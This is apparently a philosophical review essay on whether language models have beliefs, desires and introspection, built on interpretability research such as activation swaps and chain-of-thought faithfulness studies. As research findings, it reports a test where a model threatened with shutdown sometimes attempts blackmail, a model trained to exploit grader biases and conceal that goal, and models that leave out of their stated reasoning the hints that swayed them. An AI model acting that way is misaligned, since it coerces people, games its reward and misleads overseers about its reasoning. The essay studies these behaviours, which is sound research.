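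Language models that write code or use other tools can work towards an aim for a long time, but Goldstein and Levinstein see three difficulties in attributing desires to them. The aim usually comes from a user's prompt. Many agents start each session without memories of earlier ones. And their dispositions come from several sources, such as training on text, later fine-tuning and the developer's instructions, and may not form a coherent set of goals. The first difficulty seems the least serious, since an employee can sincerely want to finish a task that someone else assigned. Small changes in a prompt's wording can also produce very different behaviour. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own desires, or that a stable goal such as pleasing the user might explain the differences.

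Researchers have proposed more specific criteria for intentions. In *Intention-like representations in language models?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams considers five properties of human intentions. Their function is to make the world match their content. They can concern the distant future, and they can be abstract enough to be carried out in many ways. They involve commitment, meaning they settle a question, resist reconsideration and have to fit with other intentions. They are also building blocks of larger plans.

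One of Williams's candidates is the function vector. If a prompt contains the pairs "hot, cold" and "big, small", a language model will continue "tall" with "short". Adding up the average outputs of the attention heads that matter most for this task gives a pattern that can induce the model to produce opposites. The other candidate is an output feature, an internal feature that directly raises the probability of a particular word. When a model writes a rhyming couplet, features for possible rhymes become active before it starts the second line.

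According to Friedman and Duede's summary, Williams thinks that both candidates plausibly have the right function, can be abstract, and can concern words at least ten steps ahead. It is less clear that they involve commitment, because a model that plans to end a line with "hat" may also keep "cat" active, and "cat" influences the words in between. Williams concludes that if these states are intentions, they are intentions in a different sense from ours.

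Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a plan B and often carry out plan A in a way that leaves plan B open. This weakens the objection, but commitment requires more than preferring one option. A person who has decided on "hat" won't switch just because "cat" has become slightly more attractive. Researchers could gradually strengthen the feature for "cat" while the model is writing the line. If the model switched as soon as that feature became stronger than the one for "hat", this would look more like a continuing competition than a decision.

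### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic reported inner states that are closer to beliefs than the states probes usually find. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked mainly in Claude Sonnet 4.5 for activation patterns that prepare a model to say a particular word, whether or not it goes on to say it.

Suppose h is the list of activations at one position in the text, in one of the middle layers. A small change to h will affect the last layer at that position and at later ones. The researchers measured this effect in a thousand texts and averaged it:

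J = average of ∂h_final/∂h

J is a table that gives the average change in each last-layer activation per unit of change in each activation in h, where h is a set of activations from the middle of the network. A set of the model's weights, W, turns last-layer activations into a score for each word, so the scores for h are WJh if we ignore a rescaling step. The highest-scoring words are those that h tends to make the model output at some point. J is averaged across texts because in a single text, h may promote a word for reasons peculiar to that text.

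Each row of WJ gives the pattern for one word. Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for the activations that can be built from a small number of these patterns. Usually about 25 patterns are active at once, and they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations.

When the model is given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" becomes active, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. The researchers then exchanged the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" patterns in the activations and left everything else unchanged. For example, if the activations contained 5 units of the spider pattern and 1 unit of the ant pattern, they would contain 1 and 5 after the swap. With this change, the model answered 6 instead of 8.

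Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the answer that fits the new concept 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the middle concept had its effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has worked out the answer. This is evidence against the possibility that the swaps work simply because the spider pattern contains some of the pattern for "8".

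The researchers also built representations of the middle concepts without using J, and split each one into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases. Swapping the outside part, which was much larger, did so in 28% of cases, and in only 6% when the researchers kept the relevant J-space patterns at their original strengths. A probe could have found the concept in either part.

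In another experiment, the researchers swapped "France" for "China" while the model answered different questions about France. It gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language and Asia as the continent. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the study, points out that if each type of question drew on its own stored copy of the country, a single edit could have changed one answer at most. Evans makes the same argument about speakers who use one state to understand all ten sentences containing a name. Only 76 of 192 such swaps across countries, months, animals and number words succeeded, rising to 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. Countries worked best and number words worst. The model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in patterns that this method doesn't find.

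Gurnee and colleagues also removed the ten most active patterns at each position in a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. The model could still classify film reviews and similar texts as positive or negative, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage. With the most extensive removal, it correctly answered almost none of the questions that required an unstated middle step. It also did worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at translating, summarising, completing analogies and writing sonnets. Its performance on mathematical problems fell much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because it had less to keep track of internally.

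The model also got worse at answering trivia questions, so the division is not simply between reasoning and recall. Gurnee and colleagues say it isn't always obvious in advance which tasks need the J-space.

### Spanish, French and two kinds of state

The experiment most relevant to belief used passages in Spanish or another language, without naming the language. Gurnee and colleagues replaced the model's pattern for "Spanish" with its pattern for "French" and gave it several tasks. When asked which language the passage was in, the model answered French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. Its greeting changed from "Hola" to "Bonjour", and its answer for the currency used before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc.

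But when the model had to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. It also detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages. The pattern for the true language was about as active in these tasks as in the others, so a probe that only detected the pattern would not have shown that it mattered in some tasks and not in others.

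In this experiment, the researchers made the swap only at the positions of the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by relying on unedited patterns in the passage. A related experiment avoids this problem by making the swap at every position. It tested line breaking, which requires a model to keep track of how long lines are. When the model was continuing a text, the J-space contained no numbers, and a swap that turned lengths in the forties into lengths in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length, numbers appeared in the J-space, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65.

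These results closely match the distinction between beliefs and subdoxastic states. In Stich's example, a speaker uses a rule of grammar in every sentence but can't report it or combine it with a belief about Chomsky to reach a conclusion. Whatever keeps the model writing in Spanish similarly guides the continuation without determining what the model reports or infers. The J-space pattern meets both of Stich's requirements for a belief, since the model can report it and it combines with stored facts about authors, greetings and currencies. It also meets Evans's requirement that one belief should serve many projects.

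The wide range of inferences is a more impressive finding than the ability to report, because it isn't a result of the method. The researchers selected patterns that make the model say certain words, which partly explains the ability to report.

This is still not enough to call the pattern a belief that the passage is in Spanish. The pattern the researchers swapped represents the word "Spanish", which expresses a concept, not a proposition. A concept can also be in the J-space without the model believing anything about it. When the researchers told the model to think about citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the pattern for "orange" became active, but the model presumably did not believe that the painting was an orange.

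Chalmers's point about attitudes matters even more in a test where Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Words such as "leverage", "blackmail" and "threat" appeared in the J-space as the model read the emails, yet it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The words are compatible with the model planning blackmail, but also with it recognising that someone is tempting it to.

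"Fake" and "fictional" also appeared. When the researchers removed the patterns for these and similar words, the model stated that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 runs. The patterns therefore influenced both what the model wrote about its situation and what it did. This makes it more reasonable to say that the model believed the scenario was a test than to infer from the appearance of "blackmail" that it wanted to commit blackmail.

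After the swap, the model infers as if the passage were French but writes as if it were Spanish. Saying that it believes the passage is French, or that it believes the passage is Spanish, would mislead someone about part of its behaviour. Here it is more accurate to describe two routes through the network, one of which uses the J-space.

### What the commentators doubt

The name "global workspace" comes from a theory that information in the human brain becomes conscious when a limited-capacity system makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the comparison. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, call the study a landmark but list several differences from the brain.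 A transformer lacks the loops that keep information active in the brain, although its successive layers and written output may partly replace them. The theory requires information to enter the workspace in an all-or-nothing way. Experiments that Gurnee and colleagues added later, with inputs halfway between two countries, suggest something similar in the model, but Dehaene and Naccache don't consider it fully demonstrated. They also note that a conversation doesn't change the model's long-term connections, so it leaves no lasting memories.

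In the same collection, Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller and colleagues accept that the study's models have a set of representations that they can report and reason with, but are not yet convinced that these form a unified stream, in which shared mechanisms control what enters and what effects it has. Different representations might be available for different reasons and have little influence on one another. The unusually wide influence of the J-space patterns doesn't settle this, because we should expect a search for patterns with large effects on later words to find influential ones.

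This matters for belief because of the coherence condition. If the representations don't form a unified stream, "Spanish" and "French" may not exclude each other, and a change to one state may not lead to suitable changes in others.

Butlin and colleagues also doubt that the J-space matches the model's real workspace exactly. It has one pattern for each word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary, so "dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may have separate patterns, while "sheepdog" may have none. A better method might find patterns for concepts, or even for distinctions such as whether the dog is biting or being bitten. Chalmers's log would have to include such distinctions to record propositions rather than just concepts.

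### Believing or merely accepting

Friedman and Duede object to the strategy of finding a state and checking it against a list of criteria. A lawyer who privately doubts a witness may accept the witness's story for the purposes of a trial. She reasons from it, keeps the rest of her case consistent with it and acts on it in court, but she won't rely on it when deciding whether to lend the witness money. The philosopher Michael Bratman calls this attitude acceptance. Unlike belief, acceptance can vary with the stakes and the purpose even if the evidence stays the same.

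An accepted claim could therefore pass much the same tests as a believed one. Friedman and Duede think probes are far too coarse to distinguish the two, and that researchers must first observe behaviour in many settings. They suggest varying a model's training and standing instructions, the kind of prompt, the tools available and how much of the earlier conversation it is given. The objection is especially relevant to language models, which readily adopt a premise for the sake of a story or an argument.

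They support their proposal with an example from research on weakly electric fish. These fish find objects in the dark by sensing distortions in their own electric field. Researchers had studied how the fish respond to signals that affect the whole body. They realised only when they watched fish catching prey that such signals mainly come from other fish, while prey cause small, local distortions. This led them to a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

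A defender of internal methods can reply that they aren't restricted to a single setting. The Spanish experiment combined an intervention with several tasks, and the differences between the tasks made the result informative. Friedman and Duede could accept this, since they want to combine mechanistic tools with behavioural tests. But the experiment didn't vary the stakes or the evidence, so it can't show whether the model believed or merely accepted that the passage was in Spanish.

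The same distinction is hard to draw from behaviour alone. Suppose a message tells an agent that a backup of some files exists. The agent deletes a temporary file without checking, but looks for the backup before deleting a year's accounts. It would behave this way if it accepted the message only when little was at stake. It would also behave this way if it believed the message equally firmly in both cases, but checked the second time because a mistake would do much more harm.

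If researchers found the state that represents the backup as existing, they could compare it in the two cases. A belief should stay the same when only the stakes change, and weaken when a new message reports that the backup failed. An acceptance could disappear when the stakes rise, even without new evidence. The experiment needs both the varied settings that Friedman and Duede call for and access to the inside of the model.

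Even then, a change between settings might reflect fragmented belief rather than acceptance. Some philosophers think that a person can believe something in one context but not in another. To distinguish fragmentation from acceptance, researchers would have to change the topic of the conversation while keeping the stakes and the evidence the same.

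## Do a model's explanations of itself describe how it works?

Language models can answer questions about themselves, so a researcher could ask a model what it believed or how it reached an answer instead of running experiments. Quine objected to the same shortcut in the study of grammar. When two grammars allow the same sentences but divide a phrase differently, a linguist could "ask the natives" which division is right. But nobody has explained what would make one division right in that case. Quine called it an "oddly warped circle" to ask speakers a question that the linguist doesn't understand either, and then use their answers to give the question a meaning.

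Agreement between self-reports doesn't show that they are accurate. The psychologist Smith Stevens asked people whether one sound was twice as loud as another, and their answers varied regularly with physical volume. Quine was unsure what this regularity showed. People might have the same experience and use "twice as loud" in the same way, or they might all make the same mistake in estimating physical volume. Their experiences might even differ, but differences in how they use the words might cancel this out. Similarly, if ten language models all write that they add by carrying, they may share a method, or they may only have learned the same sentence.

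Researchers can avoid this circularity with a neural network by tracing and changing its parts to test whether it meets Evans's criterion for using one method instead of another. They can then compare their findings with the model's written explanation of its method.

### Reasons that moved nobody

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson made this kind of comparison for people, and argued in 1977 that people often have no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. When asked for their reasons, people may confidently give plausible ones based on the situation and on general beliefs about how people decide, even if those reasons did not influence their judgements.

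*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) describes a later example. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two faces and sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for their reasons. Many participants didn't notice and explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected.

Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had compared individual reports with effects measured across groups. Suppose 60 out of 100 shoppers choose the item on the right, when we would expect 50 by chance. Position may have influenced only about ten of them, so a shopper who denies being influenced could well be correct. A 2021 study in which people's choices were swapped also found that their reports drew partly on real traces of their decision, and that misleading feedback influenced them more when those traces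 were weak.

The psychologists Ericsson and Simon argued that people can often report what they were attending to during a task, but that explaining why they reached a particular result usually takes further inference. Someone can therefore accurately report what they considered and still be wrong about what led to the result.

### Carrying the one

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a case in which researchers could compare a model's explanation with its workings. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly adds 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a separately computed last digit. The researchers found these two paths by tracing which internal features contributed to the answer.

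In the path for the estimate, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92. In the path for the last digit, a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leads to a feature for sums that end in 5. The only number that ends in 5 and is within five of 92 is 95.

The researchers also tested the last-digit path outside ordinary sums. The feature for 6 and 9 is active when the model predicts the year in certain journal citations. For example, if a journal's first volume appeared in 1960, volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

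When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. They traced the answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before, so the model had not switched to the school method.

The description is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the final 5. But the trace shows the model estimating the whole sum, rather than carrying a 1 and adding the tens separately as described. This difference would matter for predicting the model's mistakes. A person who forgets to carry the 1 gets 85 instead of 95. A system whose estimate is ten too high would answer 105, which a forgotten carry can't explain.

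Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people wrote, but had to develop its own method of calculating them. Training on text strengthens whatever helps to produce 95 after "36 + 59 =", and whatever helps to produce the kind of explanation people give after a question about how someone added two numbers. Neither adjustment depends on whether the explanation matches the features that produced the sum. A model that did carry the one could learn to give the same explanation, so the explanation is weak evidence of which method a model uses.

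This doesn't make the description a lie. To lie, the model would have to represent the method it used and assert something it took to be false, and there is no sign of this in the trace.

Some of a model's reports do match what researchers find inside it. When Claude was asked for the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had used the square root of 64, and the researchers found features for that step. When it was asked for the cosine of a large number, it wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers found no trace of one. In another version of the cosine problem, the prompt suggested that the final answer was 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 to get a cosine of 0.8. Someone reading only the written steps could easily take all three for accurate accounts of the computation.

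### Reasoning before the answer

The model explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce that answer. Models often write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can influence the answer because the model uses the words it has already written to compute the next one.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) set out what a chain of thought needs to be a faithful explanation. Each step should matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the conclusion. The conclusion should depend on the written reasoning and not on some unmentioned factor. The reasoning should include all the important causes, though not every internal computation. They also expect it to meet the standards of good reasoning, although they acknowledge that a faithful account of bad reasoning would not.

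Suppose a model is asked for the perimeter of a right-angled triangle whose short sides are 5 and 12 centimetres. The third side is 13 and the perimeter is 30. If the prompt falsely states that the three sides add up to 32, and the model answers 32 without mentioning that statement, its written reasoning has left out what decided the answer. Or the model might write that the third side is 16, use 13 in the next step without comment, and still get 30. It must have got 13 from some computation it didn't write down.

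Turpin and colleagues demonstrated the problem in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the correct answer was always the same letter, such as B. The models often chose that letter for new questions, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. Their written reasoning did not mention the pattern and gave other reasons for the wrong answers.

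*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that later models, trained to reason at length before answering, mention the cues that influenced them significantly more often than other models do. But Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a suggested answer only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended these tests to twelve models with public weights. He added hints to 498 questions and looked at the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer. Depending on the model, the written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of these cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking texts but in only 28.6% of their final answers.

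Young interprets this gap as models recognising a hint's influence and suppressing it in what they tell the user. But final answers are usually much shorter than the reasoning, and a summary of the case for option C may leave out the hint along with most of the other reasoning. Acknowledgement is also hard to measure. Three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. An answer can also mention a hint without identifying it as the deciding factor.

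Even reasoning that mentions every relevant factor may come too late to affect a model's answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions an experiment in which probes showed that models' answers were fixed early, although the text they generated afterward read as if the answers were still open.

### Can an explanation help us predict a model?

Tests with planted hints look for one known cause, and they are designed to catch models out. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked instead whether explanations help an observer predict what a model will do in similar cases. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, in this study another language model, then predicts its judgement about a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The score is

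gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The gain is the share of the observer's error that explanations remove. If explanations raise the observer's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gain was between 0.11 and 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer.

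So these explanations carry information, but 5 to 15% of them, depending on the model, misled every observer. In one, GPT-5.2 had to choose between a car continuing straight on and killing four men, and swerving and killing four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that with equal numbers it followed the principle of not actively intervening. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. That second choice contradicts the stated principle, which suggests that the sex of the victims influenced the decision.

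An explanation could pass this test without describing a mechanism. "I gave a lot of weight to the patient's age" could predict a model's judgements well even if nothing inside the model resembled weighing. In Quine's terms, the explanation would fit the model's behaviour, but we would need experiments on the model's inner workings to find out whether it also describes a mechanism.

The causes of a model's behaviour may also be very different from the reasons people usually give. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) examines a mistake in the model Gemma-3-27B's explanation of some code. The explanation said that a function returned whole numbers from 2 to 9, when the correct range was 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses when the function's inputs were named "max" and "min", but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed them "a" and "b".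 The original names had apparently caused the mistake, so an account of it that covered the arithmetic but not the names would have missed the cause.

### Turning activations into sentences

If a model's own account is unreliable, perhaps another system could read its activations and describe them in English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained pairs of language models to do this. One model receives the activations h from a layer of the model under study and writes a description. The other receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training reduces the average error

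‖h − ĥ‖²

where ĥ is the reconstruction. To measure success, the researchers compare this error with the error from always guessing the average activations. If guessing the average gives an error of 10 and the reconstruction gives an error of 3, the descriptions have captured 70% of the variation. The systems in the study captured 60 to 80%.

This formula does not require the descriptions to be true or even readable. To get readable English, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of the text leading up to the activations, then penalised large departures from the style of those summaries.

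The descriptions can be useful. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, and suggested that it had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions into English but not the answers.

Šekrst and Geld argue that a description can identify a set of activations without explaining what they do. They imagine a description roughly like this: the state is active on words like "sorry", and it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The mention of "sorry" might be enough to reconstruct the activations. If so, deleting the claim about softening bad news wouldn't affect the score. Replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class would lower the score only if the new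 words made the reconstruction worse, regardless of whether the claim was true.

Šekrst and Geld's argument is conceptual, with no new experiment, but the design of the system supports it. The model that reconstructs the activations is a copy of the original that stops at the layer they come from. The activations' effect on the original model's behavior depends on its later layers, which play no part in the error that training reduces. Two models with the same early layers and different later ones would have the same activations at that layer but could behave quite differently, and the same description would score equally well for both.

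Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions often contained false claims about the text the model was reading, and that these did not become rarer as the reconstructions improved. They recommend using the descriptions to find hypotheses and testing those in other ways. In one test, a description suggested that Claude was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions and added the difference to the model's activations. The line then ended in the new rhyme about half the time.

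In another test, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt included information that even numbers would be rewarded. The model nearly always gave an even number. Changing "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description and applying the difference in the same way made odd numbers much more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description had captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld agree that the state influences the choice, but say it could be a representation of the instructions or a disposition to produce a certain output. Either way, the evidence about what the state does comes from the intervention, not from the successful reconstruction.

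Karvonen and colleagues found the same gap in practice when they asked Claude Opus 4.8 to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter another model's behaviour. Its predictions did not improve with access to descriptions of that model's activations, or to either of two other tools for reading activations. The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but when the change did alter behaviour, they stated that one caused the other in only 0.6% of cases. The same kinds of tool have helped researchers investigate models trained to hide something, perhaps because a hidden topic stands out when the prompt doesn't mention it.

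The descriptions this method produces are better evidence of what information the activations contain than of what the model does with it. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of the method, describes activations as encoding "Claude's thoughts", so readers could easily conclude that the descriptions reveal why Claude acts as it does.

### "I don't know" and "I want"

Models also produce statements such as "I know" and "I want". Training shapes these statements too, and researchers can sometimes trace what else training has changed.

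Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a plain text about Michael Batkin, an invented name, with pickleball as the sport he plays. When a user asked in a conversation which sport Batkin plays, the model's reply was that it could find no record of him. According to Anthropic, training has given the assistant a default tendency to respond that it can't answer. Features for familiar names suppress this tendency, so the model answers when someone asks about the basketball player Michael Jordan. When the researchers activated such features artificially, the model's answer was that Batkin plays chess.

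Training has made the response "I don't know" depend on an internal state that usually distinguishes people the model has information about from people it doesn't. But this state tracks the familiarity of a name more closely than whether the model has the answer. If a name is familiar but the model has little other information about the person, the state can still suppress "I don't know", and the model then gives a made-up answer.

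Training can also stop a model from accurately reporting an internal state without removing that state. Researchers trained a version of Claude to please automated graders by exploiting their known biases, such as a supposed liking for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. They also penalised it for mentioning these biases, and it became reluctant to reveal its goal when asked. But features for the biases were still active. In one example, suppressing them reduced the probability of such a verse from about 48% to 12%. If training has discouraged a model from admitting that it has a goal, its denial is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

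Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, tested what changes when a model is trained to explain itself. They gave Qwen3-8B questions with a hint and trained it to state whether its answer would change without the hint. The training examples described the original model's behaviour, but the training also changes how the model answers ordinary questions, so some examples become out of date. For instance, the original model might answer A with the hint and B without it. If the trained model answers B both times, the statement "my answer would change" is true of the original model but false of the trained one.

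The researchers trained one version of the model only on the explanations. For another, they added a penalty for changes in behaviour, so that training reduced

explanation error + λ × change in behaviour

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The behaviour of this second version still changed somewhat, but its explanations kept up. When its new behaviour differed from the original, its explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints. On moral judgements the figure was 82%, and on decisions about whether to refuse a request it was 63%. Without the penalty, behaviour changed more, and the explanations described the original model better than the current one.

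Guo and colleagues then copied activations between pairs of questions and measured the effects on both the answer and the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 in the version trained with the penalty and 0.53 in the other version. Some correlation is expected, since the answer and the explanation both depend on processing the same question, but the difference suggests that the first version's explanations rely more on the processes that produce its answers.

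Both versions learned from the same examples and could write the same sentences about themselves. Those sentences are better evidence about the first version than about the second, but nobody could tell this from their wording. The sentences concern what the model would answer, not what it wants or experiences. Šekrst and Geld cite two studies from 2026 which suggest that the vocabulary models use for their own states also comes from training. The words could still match something in the model, since people also learn the word "want" from others.

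### Whose states are they?

When a model writes "I want to help", it is also unclear who "I" refers to. Developers train it to write as an assistant with a certain name and manner, and users can ask it to write as a pirate or a doctor. Researchers call such a character a persona. *Fictionalism about Personas* distinguishes three views of what happens when a model adopts one.

Realists hold that the model has the persona's mental states. On this view, "I want to help" can report something the model wants.

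Simulationists hold that the model simulates the persona. On this view, the desire belongs to the simulated assistant, which leaves open whether a simulated desire is a real one. The answer depends on whether desires are more like sums, which a simulated calculator really produces, or like rain, which a simulated storm does not.

According to fictionalists, the model produces text about a fictional character. On this view, "I want to help" is true in the same way as "Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street". The character wants to help, but it doesn't follow that anything real has that desire.

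*Fictionalism about Personas* defends this last view of the assistant. It argues that fictionalism explains why attributing beliefs and desires to a persona is useful, and that realism can't explain how training would give a model these states. The second claim seems too strong, because the J-space experiments found states, produced by training, that a model can report and use in many kinds of inference. But a fictionalist could reply that a writer also has to keep track of what a character believes, so such states may be about the character without being the model's own beliefs.

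A harder problem for fictionalists is that an assistant, unlike Holmes, can act outside its story, by sending emails or deleting files if someone gives it the means. The fictionalist can coherently say that the model deletes the file while writing what the assistant would do. But then the assistant's fictional desire corresponds to a real state in the model that makes the deletion more likely. Researchers still have to find out what that state is and how it works, whether or not they are fictionalists.

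*Fictionalism about Personas* recommends distinguishing a model's properties from those of its characters, and experiments can help with this. Anthropic's researchers trained a model to please biased graders. One feature for those biases was active in all of 100 short texts when they were presented as conversations with an assistant, but in only one of them without that format. The goal of pleasing graders therefore seems to be tied to the assistant persona. The feature for adding 6 and 9, however, is active in sums, tables and journal citations, whoever is supposed to be writing. When the assistant explains a sum by saying "I carried the one", the explanation suits a character who talks as if they learned arithmetic at school, but it misdescribes how the model did the sum.

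### When a report is evidence

A model's report about itself is evidence of a state to the extent that the model would be less likely to make the report without that state. Suppose a model writes "I know this" before 90% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. The phrase then multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by 4.5. If further training teaches the model to write the phrase before every answer, the factor falls to 1, even if its answers are just as accurate as before.

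Even a reliable report may not be about an intentional state. A warning light on a car reliably indicates low oil pressure, but the car doesn't believe that its oil pressure is low. A model's statement that it wants something is evidence of a desire only if the state that produces the statement also functions as a desire.

Suppose a company trains its shopping assistant on conversations that include the sentence "I want to save you money". If the assistant repeats the sentence but recommends the same products as before, the training conversations are enough to explain the sentence, and we have no reason to assume a desire. If it also starts to recommend cheaper products, training may have produced a desire, or two separate habits, writing the sentence and choosing low prices.

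To test whether an assistant's claim that it wants to save the user money describes what guides its recommendations, researchers could look for an internal state that affects both. If suppressing that state changed the recommendations and stopped the claim, the two would be connected. Researchers could then check whether the same state leads the assistant to look for discount codes or suggest repairing an old product, if neither appeared in the training conversations. If it does, the state helps to save the user money by different means, as a desire to do so should, and the assistant's claim is evidence of that state. If the state only makes the assistant pick the lowest number in a list of prices, it is better described as a preference for low prices in lists, and "I want to save you money" is better explained as a sentence that training has attached to that preference.

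## Can a model detect and report its own inner states?

Researchers can create a state inside a model instead of looking for one that the model reports. For example, they can add the activation pattern for "bread" while the model is running, then ask whether it notices anything. Because they know what they added, they know what a true report would be. Some models sometimes correctly report the added concept. Whether this counts as introspection depends on how the model produces its answer and on how strictly we define introspection.

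### What introspection requires

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four criteria for a model's report about its own state, including accuracy, groundedness and internality. A report is *grounded* if it would have been different had the state been different. A model's statement that it is a transformer is accurate but not grounded, because the model learned to produce it in training and doesn't inspect its architecture to write it. *Internality* requires the state to affect the report by a route inside the model, not through text the model has already written. If a model keeps mentioning bread and then writes that it seems preoccupied with bread, the report fails this criterion because it relies only on text that any reader could see.

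The last criterion, *metacognitive representation*, requires the model to register the fact about its state before putting it into words. Suppose researchers stimulate the pattern for "love" and ask the model what it is thinking about. It may begin with "I am thinking about" because that is a natural way to answer, then write "love" because the stimulation makes that word more likely. The answer is true, but the model had not registered its state until it wrote the word. Lindsey acknowledges having only indirect evidence that any model meets this criterion.

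In *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, Comsa and Shanahan (2025) propose a less demanding, "lightweight" definition. A model introspects if it accurately reports an internal state and that state helped cause the report. In their main example, a model writes a sentence about elephants, then reports, based on that sentence, whether its temperature (the setting that controls how randomly it picks words) is high or low.

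Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) argue in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* that a correct self-report can be caused by the state it describes without being introspective. Suppose someone takes a sleeping man's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes up. He can now say correctly that he has a fever, and the fever helped to cause his answer, but he hasn't introspected because he lacks privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) illustrates such access with hunger: you know that you are hungry without observing your own behaviour. Song, Lederman and colleagues therefore require introspection to be more reliable than any process available to a third party that uses the same amount of computation or less.

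Models failed a test of whether they can detect their own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random their output is. Researchers asked four models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, to write "factual" or "crazy" sentences at various temperatures and then judge whether the temperature was high or low. The models nearly always answered high after a crazy sentence and low after a factual one, whatever the actual temperature. They were no better at judging their own temperature than another model's, and no better than chance at either.

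In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) think introspection requires both privileged access and second-order computation, meaning that the report must come from a state that represents something about another state. Being sensitive to inner states is not enough, since every layer of a network responds to the activations of the layer before it. They imagine a rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the size of some activation vector exceeds a threshold. This rule could be very reliable, but it doesn't monitor anything in their sense.

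### Predicting and describing oneself

In *Looking Inward*, an early test, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict features of how they would reply to a prompt, such as the reply's second character. The models did this better than other models trained on the same facts about those replies. This suggests privileged access, but a model could succeed by working out its reply and then reading off the second character, which doesn't require representing its own states.

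The advantage may also have a duller explanation. Two models differ in many ways, so one may predict itself better just because it resembles itself more than the other model does. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, dealt with this by comparing 21 open models with close relatives, in some cases the same model trained from a different random start. They used pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical. A model's direct preference between sentences S₁ and S₂ is

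log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

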